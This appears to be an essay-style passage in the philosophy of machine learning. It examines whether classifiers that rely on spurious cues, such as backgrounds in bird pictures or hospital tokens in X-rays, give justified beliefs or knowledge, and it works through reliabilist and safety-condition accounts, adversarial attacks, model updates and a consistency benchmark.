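| Waterbirds | 475, all correct | 25, of which 5 correct |
| Landbirds | 25, of which 5 correct | 475, all correct |

For the belief "this is a waterbird", we count all 500 waterbirds and the 20 landbirds that the classifier mistakes for waterbirds. The classifier is right about 480 of these 520 pictures, or 92%.

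The classifier's measured reliability depends on which inputs count as similar. Suppose it correctly identifies a duck on grass. If similar pictures must have the same kind of background, only the 25 waterbirds on land count, and the classifier gets 20% of them right. If only the bird matters, all 520 waterbirds count, and it gets 92% right. For a duck on a lake, the same-background rule leaves 495 waterbirds, of which the classifier gets 475 right, or 96%.

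Buijsman suggests that a distance between inputs could settle which ones are similar. As an example he gives a measure that adds up the differences between two inputs *x* and *x*′, one variable at a time:

dist(*x*, *x*′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |*x*<sub>k</sub> − *x*′<sub>k</sub>| / *m*<sub>k</sub>.

Here *k* runs over the variables and *m*<sub>k</sub> is the typical variation in variable *k*. Accounting for this variation keeps income, which varies by thousands, from outweighing age on a loan application. For a picture, each variable is a pixel's value.

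Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures show similar things. Take a row of eight pixels from a chest X-ray in which a cloudy patch covers the third and fourth:

- Original: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0
- The patient has moved: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0
- The patch has gone: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0

If every pixel has a typical variation of 1, the distance from the original is 4 when the patient has moved and 2 when the patch is gone. By this measure, a clear lung is closer to the original than the same diseased lung a few centimetres to the side. In a full X-ray, moving the patient that far changes pixels along every rib, while removing a hospital's metal token changes only a small corner.

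Distances between a network's internal features might handle movement better. But a network that relies on the background may represent two pictures of lakes as similar even if they show different birds. Its reliance on backgrounds would then partly determine which cases it had to get right.

Buijsman also requires that the changes be plausible, and this largely determines which cases count. A face can plausibly have a different nose but not a third eye. When young birds recognise a parent by the red spot on its beak, the range of cases should include slightly different beak shapes and different lighting, but not a green spot. Yet he counts a change in a barn's colour as fairly small. This makes sense because barns come in many colours, while the parents' spots do not. Choosing the cases therefore requires knowing what barns and birds are like in some part of the world, as well as how similar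 the pictures are.

Buijsman's verdicts on Athena and Fortuna also depend on this. Fortuna is probably unjustified, because her rule fails when a barn is a different colour. Athena is justified if the district is small, because the range then includes real barns elsewhere. She is unjustified if the facades cover a region so large and varied that they fill the range, although she may be blameless and have no better way to form beliefs. Buijsman accepts this result, but philosophers who measure reliability in the conditions that shaped Athena's abilities would not, because her abilities are the same in both districts.

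### Shortcuts that work locally

The requirement that reliability be no accident seems designed to exclude shortcuts, but Buijsman leaves a full account of it for later work. Peter Unger's theory of knowledge had a similar gap. It held that knowing something means that it is not at all accidental that one is right, and Goldman objected in 1976 that the notion of "non-accidentality" itself needed explaining.

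Buijsman suggests that calibration, such as training on suitable data, can make reliability more than an accident. A learned shortcut easily meets that standard. The bird classifier does well on matching backgrounds because it was trained on many of them, and the pneumonia network learned to use the hospital's token in the same way. As long as the same kinds of patient go to the same hospitals, the network's accuracy is not accidental in this sense. Burge's explanation requirement is stricter, and the token probably fails it.

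Suppose Fortuna had spent a year in the district, inspecting the back of every building and correcting her guesses until yellow was the only sign of a barn she still used. Her rule would be the same as before, and it would be right about the same buildings. But she would now have calibrated it, and it seems harder to deny that her beliefs about barns in the district are justified. She would have no reason, though, to trust the rule in the next district.

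Under Buijsman's proposal, a shortcut can therefore count as reliable if the range contains few cases where the cue appears without the class, or the class without the cue. The plausibility requirement limits this. Ducks often walk on grass, so a fair range for a picture of a duck on a lake should probably include the same duck on the bank. The bird classifier is right about all the ducks on the lake and 20% of those on the bank. Its overall accuracy is 60% if we give the two backgrounds equal weight, compared with 96% when we count only water.

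Worst-group accuracy, which is 20% here, doesn't require choosing weights. Someone still has to choose the groups, though, and the lowest figure may come from a group that a particular user never encounters. For a camera pointed at open water, the classifier's accuracy on ducks in a meadow is irrelevant, and its reliability depends partly on how often crows come to drink.

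## Right answers from the wrong cue: reliability, safety and knowledge

A classifier that relies on the background labels every bird photographed on a lake "waterbird". If nearly all the birds there are ducks, a warden who trusts the classifier will nearly always be right. But it would also label a crow on the water a waterbird, so even philosophers who accept that the warden's beliefs are justified may deny that she knows what kind of bird is on the lake.

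### Computational reliabilism

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) adapts process reliabilism to algorithms. His view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán counts an algorithm as reliable if it tends to give mostly true outputs over a suitable range of cases; a good record so far is not enough.

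The user does not need to understand the algorithm's inner workings. Scientists trust a microscope because of the laws of optics behind its design, the training of the people who use it, and a community that can accept or reject what they report. Durán looks for similar evidence about algorithms, which he calls reliability indicators, and sorts it into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates and validation. For example, researchers can compare the course of disease that an algorithm predicts with the records of earlier patients.
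- Scientific practice includes expert knowledge and how well the algorithm's categories and assumptions fit what the field already knows.
- Social assessment includes debate, replication and clinical trials.

A good score on one type does not guarantee a good score on the others. Durán mentions a network that predicted pneumonia risk and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This matched the records, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively. But doctors expected a prediction that assumed the same care for everyone, and a doctor who read it that way might have sent home patients with asthma who needed treatment.

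Durán's main example of accuracy without justification is a face classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. It scored 0.954, which is the probability that it ranks a random photograph of a convicted or wanted person above a random one of a person with no convictions. Durán reads the score as being right about 95% of the time, but says this doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contained no information about either.

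Wu and Zhang also retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence against overfitting, but it is not evidence against a shortcut. If the two groups of photographs differed in some way unrelated to faces, that difference would predict the real labels but not random ones, just as a real difference in faces would. Wu and Zhang tried to account for lighting, angle and clothing, but they could only account for cues they had thought of.

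The example also exposes an ambiguity in computational reliabilism. If the face classifier is right 95% of the time over the relevant cases, it is reliable by Durán's definition, even if criminologists reject it. The indicators might be evidence of reliability, so that a poor fit with criminology is a reason to expect errors on other photographs. Or they might be further requirements, in which case justification takes more than reliability. Durán's text supports both readings, since he calls good performance necessary but not sufficient. The warden's classifier is very accurate on the lake but does not use anything that ornithologists would recognise as a sign of a duck, so she is justified on the first reading but probably not on the second.

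In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan worry that computational reliabilism may be circular because it may presuppose the kind of assessment that it should provide. Two of the safeguards they find in the theory are a history of successful use and the trust of experts. Both work best in a field with settled standards for using a model, but machine learning often disrupts those standards. Judges, for example, have no agreed view of how far to rely on algorithmic risk scores.

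### The stopped clock and the Blue Bus

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that even a reliable algorithm may not deserve trust. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To trust an algorithm is to treat its output as enough for belief, without further inquiry.
2. It is appropriate to believe something only if one knows it.
3. An algorithm is therefore trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.
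4. A reliable algorithm may not put them in that position.
5. So reliability is not enough for trust.

Two standard examples support the fourth step. In the first, a clock has stopped at 8:14, and someone happens to look at it at 8:14. Her belief about the time is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right. But she doesn't know the time, because the clock would have shown 8:14 whenever she looked.

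In the second example, a bus has caused a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Anyone who blames the company in such cases will be right far more often than wrong. But the size of its fleet has no direct bearing on who caused this crash, and most people think a court should not hold the company liable on that evidence alone.

Reading a clock is a good method that fails here because of bad luck in the surroundings, whereas blaming the biggest company, as in the Blue Bus case, depends on luck every time. Vandenburgh thinks an algorithm with a shortcut may be closer to the Blue Bus case. A COVID-19 detector that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders, as in the X-ray study by DeGrave and colleagues, depends on how the patient happened to be positioned. In an extreme case, if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient as free of it is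 right 98% of the time without responding to any patient's condition.

The second step is the easiest to resist. Doctors often act on probabilities, and one who reads the algorithm's answer "pneumonia" as "pneumonia is 90% likely" can sensibly order a further test or start a harmless treatment without knowing that the patient has pneumonia. Vandenburgh can reply that the doctor is using the algorithm without trusting it, since the first step defines trust as accepting the answer outright. The conclusion therefore applies mainly to systems whose answers people accept without checking.

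### The safety condition

Vandenburgh uses the safety condition to explain what the person looking at the stopped clock lacks. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. More exactly, let *w* be the actual situation, *w*′ another possible one, and *d* the distance between them. A belief that *p* is safe in *w* if

*p* is true in every *w*′ with *d*(*w*, *w*′) < *ε* in which the person still believes *p*.

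At 8:15 the clock would still have shown 8:14, and the same belief would have been false. That situation differs very little from the actual one, so the belief is unsafe. The belief about the Blue Bus company is also unsafe, because another company's bus could easily have caused the crash without changing the statistics.

For someone who relies on an algorithm, the situations to check are nearby ones in which the algorithm gives the same answer. Comparing images is an unreliable way to measure how near two situations are. As the row of X-ray pixels in the previous section showed, a patient who moves only a few centimetres can produce a very different grid of numbers. Conversely, Vandenburgh imagines a hacker who replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of one from a patient with COVID-19. The two images are identical, but a great deal would have to change in the hospital to turn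 one situation into the other.

### Swapping the bird

Suppose two classifiers label a picture of a gull on water "gull", but one relies on the background and the other on the shape of the bird. Vandenburgh proposes testing them by replacing the gull with a warbler, a land bird, and keeping the water.

| Picture | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gull on water | Gull | Gull |
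| Warbler on water | Gull | Warbler |
| Gull on land | Warbler | Gull |

After the swap, the background classifier still answers "gull", so a user who trusted that answer would be wrong. If the swapped picture represents a nearby situation, the original answer was unsafe, even though it was correct. The shape classifier gives a different answer after the swap, so the swap does not show that its original answer was unsafe.

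Moving the gull to land also reveals that the classifier relies on the background, but it does not test whether the answer "gull" was safe. The classifier now answers "warbler", so its user no longer believes that the bird is a gull, and the safety of that belief was the question. Safety is therefore closer to the second requirement on counterfactual images, that the answer should change when the relevant part of the picture changes. A model could pass many tests with altered backgrounds and still give unsafe answers because it relies on some other cue.

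### How likely a nearby case has to be

Warblers seldom appear on water, so the swapped picture may not count as a nearby case. Vandenburgh acknowledges that animals and backgrounds are not independent, but notes that one can change each separately. This shows that the swap is possible, but it doesn't show that the swap could easily have happened.

Elsewhere, Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility is nearby if its probability, given the algorithm's answer, is above some threshold. The example is a detector that recognises COVID-19 reliably but also labels SARS, a related disease, as COVID-19. Suppose it makes no other errors, and a hospital tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have COVID-19 and one has SARS. The probability that a given positive answer belongs to the SARS patient is 1/101, or about 1%. In another hospital, where 100 of the 1,000 patients have COVID-19 and 50 have SARS, the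 probability that a positive answer belongs to a SARS patient is 50/150, or about 33%.

With a threshold of 5%, SARS is a remote possibility in the first hospital and a nearby one in the second. Every positive answer in the second hospital is therefore unsafe, including the 100 correct ones. The detector is still 95% accurate there overall, because it is right about all the patients who have neither disease. As in Goldman's fake barn case, a method that works well in general fails to give knowledge in a particular place.

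Under the same threshold, whether the bird classifier's correct answers are safe depends on how often the shortcut fails. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures, half of gulls and half of warblers, with 95% of each species on the matching background. The background classifier answers "gull" 500 times, and 25 of those birds (5%) are warblers. Its correct answers are unsafe if the threshold is 1% and safe if it is 10%. On the warden's lake, where perhaps one bird in a thousand is a crow, correct answers would be safe under either threshold.

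This is hard to reconcile with Vandenburgh's claim that a background classifier can be very reliable in practice and still fail the safety test. If probability determines which cases are nearby, a shortcut that rarely fails will pass the test. We could instead count a warbler on water as nearby because it differs from the original case in only one respect, but then rarity should not matter for the warbler or for SARS in the first hospital.

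The Blue Bus case raises a similar problem. Suppose the company ran 99.9% of the buses. If a belief is safe when its chance of error is below 1%, then the belief that the company was guilty is safe, yet many people would still say that nobody knows whose bus it was. Part of the problem seems to be that the evidence isn't connected to the particular crash. Requiring such a connection is close to Burge's explanation requirement and doesn't depend on how often the method goes wrong.

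### A cue that never changes the answer

A spurious cue can also enter a model's calculation without making any answer unsafe. In an example of Vandenburgh's, a model receives two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and has to say what *x* is. It computes

*z* = *x* + 0.3*xy*

and answers "*x* = 1" if *z* is greater than 0.5, and "*x* = 0" otherwise. The second input is irrelevant to the task.

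| *x* | *y* | *z* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *x* = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *x* = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *x* = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | *x* = 1 |

When both inputs are 1, *y* raises the total from 1 to 1.3, so a method that explains the answer by listing the inputs that contributed to it could reasonably include both. But changing *y* never changes the answer, and the answer is right in all four cases, so it is safe. In the terms of the earlier sections, the model encodes the irrelevant cue, but its cue use is zero.

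A small change to the formula lets the irrelevant input cause errors. With *z* = *x* + 0.6*y*, the inputs *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 give *z* = 0.6, so the model wrongly answers "*x* = 1". When both inputs are 1, its answer is correct but unsafe, because it would have given the same answer with *x* = 0 and *y* still 1.

Vandenburgh's original formula can also cause errors if the model has to estimate *x* from a picture. The model might estimate 0.45 when the true value is 0. Without *y*, the total stays at 0.45 and the answer is right, but *y* = 1 raises the total to 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.585 and makes the answer wrong. The irrelevant input determines the answer for every estimate between about 0.385 and 0.5, so it does harm in the unclear cases.

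In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, a trained network resembled the harmless version. It kept the shortcut but could still classify both ordinary examples and exceptions. A heatmap that highlights the background is therefore a reason to test a model further, and Vandenburgh treats such evidence as open to correction. The bird swap is a better test because it measures the effect on the model's answer.

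### Possible attacks and likely attacks

Vandenburgh argues that adversarial attacks threaten a model's knowledge only if the model works in a place where attacks are likely enough. The mere possibility of an attack seems to make every answer of an ordinary network unsafe, since a tiny change to the image could have produced the same answer for a different object. But people can also be deliberately deceived. A zoo could paint mules to look like zebras, and a good liar can mislead almost anyone, yet we still learn things by looking and by listening to others.

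On this view, a hospital can protect its doctors' knowledge by keeping intruders out of its computers, without making the neural network more robust. Vandenburgh makes an exception for settings that nobody can secure and where attackers are skilled. People who post photographs on social media, for example, may alter them to defeat facial recognition.

On Buijsman's account, by contrast, adversarial cases fall within the range of evaluation whether or not an attack is likely, because an adversarial image is extremely similar to the original. If a doctor's network is vulnerable but well protected, her belief may meet Vandenburgh's condition for knowledge, even though the network's vulnerability counts against her justification on Buijsman's account. This is strange because most philosophers think that knowledge requires justification, so we would expect the test for knowledge to be the stricter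 one.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because reliability is the share of cases the network gets right. Most small changes to an image are harmless, as random noise was for the linear classifier. If all similar images count equally, adversarial ones are so rare that they barely reduce the network's reliability. They make a large difference only if we judge the network by its worst case, as tests of adversarial robustness do. Buijsman's requirement that changes be plausible might also exclude a pattern that never occurs without an attacker.

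Vandenburgh's standard is better for deciding whether to believe a particular answer. Its weakness is that users may not know how likely an attack is, and the likelihood can rise suddenly if someone publishes an easy method.

### Rare but egregious errors

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) answers an objection that the philosopher Paul Humphreys raised in a 2020 talk. Humphreys argued that a single error can be so bad that we should stop calling an algorithm reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. For example, a face-recognition system might identify the right suspect in thousands of cases before making its first error and picking out an innocent person. That error is statistically insignificant, but Humphreys thought it could undermine the belief that the system is a source of knowledge.

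Durán's reply depends on what caused the error:

- If the error was random, such as a one-off fault in a calculation, the algorithm can remain reliable. To find out, Durán suggests running it again under similar conditions. If independent runs produce the same error, the fault is almost certainly systematic.
- If conditions have changed, as when people begin to wear face masks, we should suspend our judgement that the algorithm is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm.
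- If the evidence for reliability was of the wrong kind, as with the face classifier that relied on accuracy alone, we have to replace it with better evidence once that becomes available.
- If nobody had thought to look for the relevant evidence, the community of users has to discover the gap. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were under her name.

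The rerun test is of limited use for image classifiers. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so nearly all its errors count as systematic. The test is right to classify shortcut errors this way, but it does not show how much they matter. Some failures also make a second run impossible. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch because its software, reused from Ariane 4, could not store a speed value that was too large for the available space. Durán treats this as a case of relying on the wrong evidence, since success on Ariane 4 did not show that the software suited Ariane 5.

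He accepts that his conditions probably don't cover every case, but thinks Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory can provide. Another reply is to separate how often errors occur from how serious they are. One error in 10,000 cases may be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs and unacceptable in one that identifies suspects. We can demand higher reliability from the second program without saying that the same error rate makes it less reliable.

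This reply does not deal with errors that reveal which cue a system uses. In a well-known example that Durán discusses, a classifier labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf because it relied on the snow. If the test pictures contained only one such husky, the error would barely affect the accuracy. But it would give us reason to doubt the correct answers too, since the classifier may also have recognised the wolves by the snow. Humphreys's objection is most convincing here, although the doubt comes from the classifier's reliance on snow rather than the seriousness of the mistake, and a trivial error could have revealed the same reliance.

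### When the data and the model change

A hospital also has to decide what to do when a doctor and a network disagree. Computational reliabilism suggests that it should side with whichever is more reliable. Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that this is not enough to resolve such disagreements at present, because people seldom know which one that is.

One reason is that the comparison depends on which patients are included. Suppose a network is right about 846 of 900 younger patients and 74 of 100 older ones, while a doctor is right about 90% of each group. The network is more accurate overall (92% to 90%), but the doctor is more accurate for older patients (90% to 74%). Hatherley sees no obvious reason to prefer one level of comparison, so the problem of choosing a range of evaluation arises again.

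The comparison can also go out of date. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, or news of a celebrity's illness may bring in many more people who fear they have the same disease. Developers often respond by retraining the network on new data. However, the updated network may give a different answer to the same input, and users usually cannot find out why. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can end up with networks that give conflicting answers.

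An update can make a model more accurate overall and still mislead its users. Suppose the old version was right about 90 of 100 scans and the new one is right about 92. The new version might be right about only 84 of the 90 scans that the old one got right, plus 8 of the other 10. Its compatibility with the old version, in a measure that Hatherley discusses, is 84/90, or about 93%. A doctor who had learned when to trust the old version would now be misled about six scans on which it used to be right. Hatherley reports that updates can sharply lower the combined performance of people and their systems until users adjust.

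The argument does not refute Durán's definition of justification, because he accepts that reliability can be local and that the evidence for it can go out of date. But to follow his advice, a hospital needs to know how reliable the current version of a model is for its current patients, and a validation study of last year's version may not be enough.

### Does consistency measure safety?

Safety depends on what could easily have happened, so researchers cannot determine it from a model's record. They can assess it better by asking a model the same question repeatedly and then changing the question slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, which Faisal (2026), in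 *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes as one original and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the questions, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols.

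Some of the drop comes from requiring several right answers together. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of the time. The lower score is therefore not evidence of a separate fault, but it is more useful to someone who needs every answer to be right.

The models also fail more often on these questions than on easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would seem absurd. To estimate how often a model's answers are unsafe in ordinary use, we would need questions in the proportions that users ask them.

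Repeated tries on the same picture measure something slightly different from safety as Vandenburgh defines it. Suppose a picture shows four mugs without steam, and a model answers "four" on three tries and "five" on the fourth. The answer "four" is true every time the model gives it, so these tries do not make that answer unsafe. The fourth try would count against it under a broader condition, which requires that the same method could not easily have produced a false answer. This condition seems more useful to someone who gets only one answer, because she cannot tell which of the four tries it came from.

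The variants can test safety more directly, but only if they change the right answer and leave the misleading cue in place. The background classifier would get a perfect score on a family of four pictures of gulls on water. Adding a picture of a warbler on water would reveal that it relies on the background. A variant that only rewords the question is useful for testing whether the wording affects the model, but it does not test whether the model relies on the water.

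A model can therefore be consistent and unsafe. It can also fail a family even though some of its correct answers in that family are safe, because a failure on one layout may be unrelated to how the model handled another. The family score does not distinguish these unrelated failures from related ones.

CounterCount, the test with altered numbers of legs and wheels, has nearly the opposite strengths. Each pair of images changes the right answer but keeps the cue that suggests the usual one, as a test of safety should. A model that answers "four" for an ordinary dog and again for the same dog with five legs would have answered "four" to the first image whatever the number of legs. But five-legged dogs are so rare that the first answer may still be safe by Vandenburgh's probability test. Pictures of dogs that have lost a leg would make a fairer test, since vets will photograph some of them.
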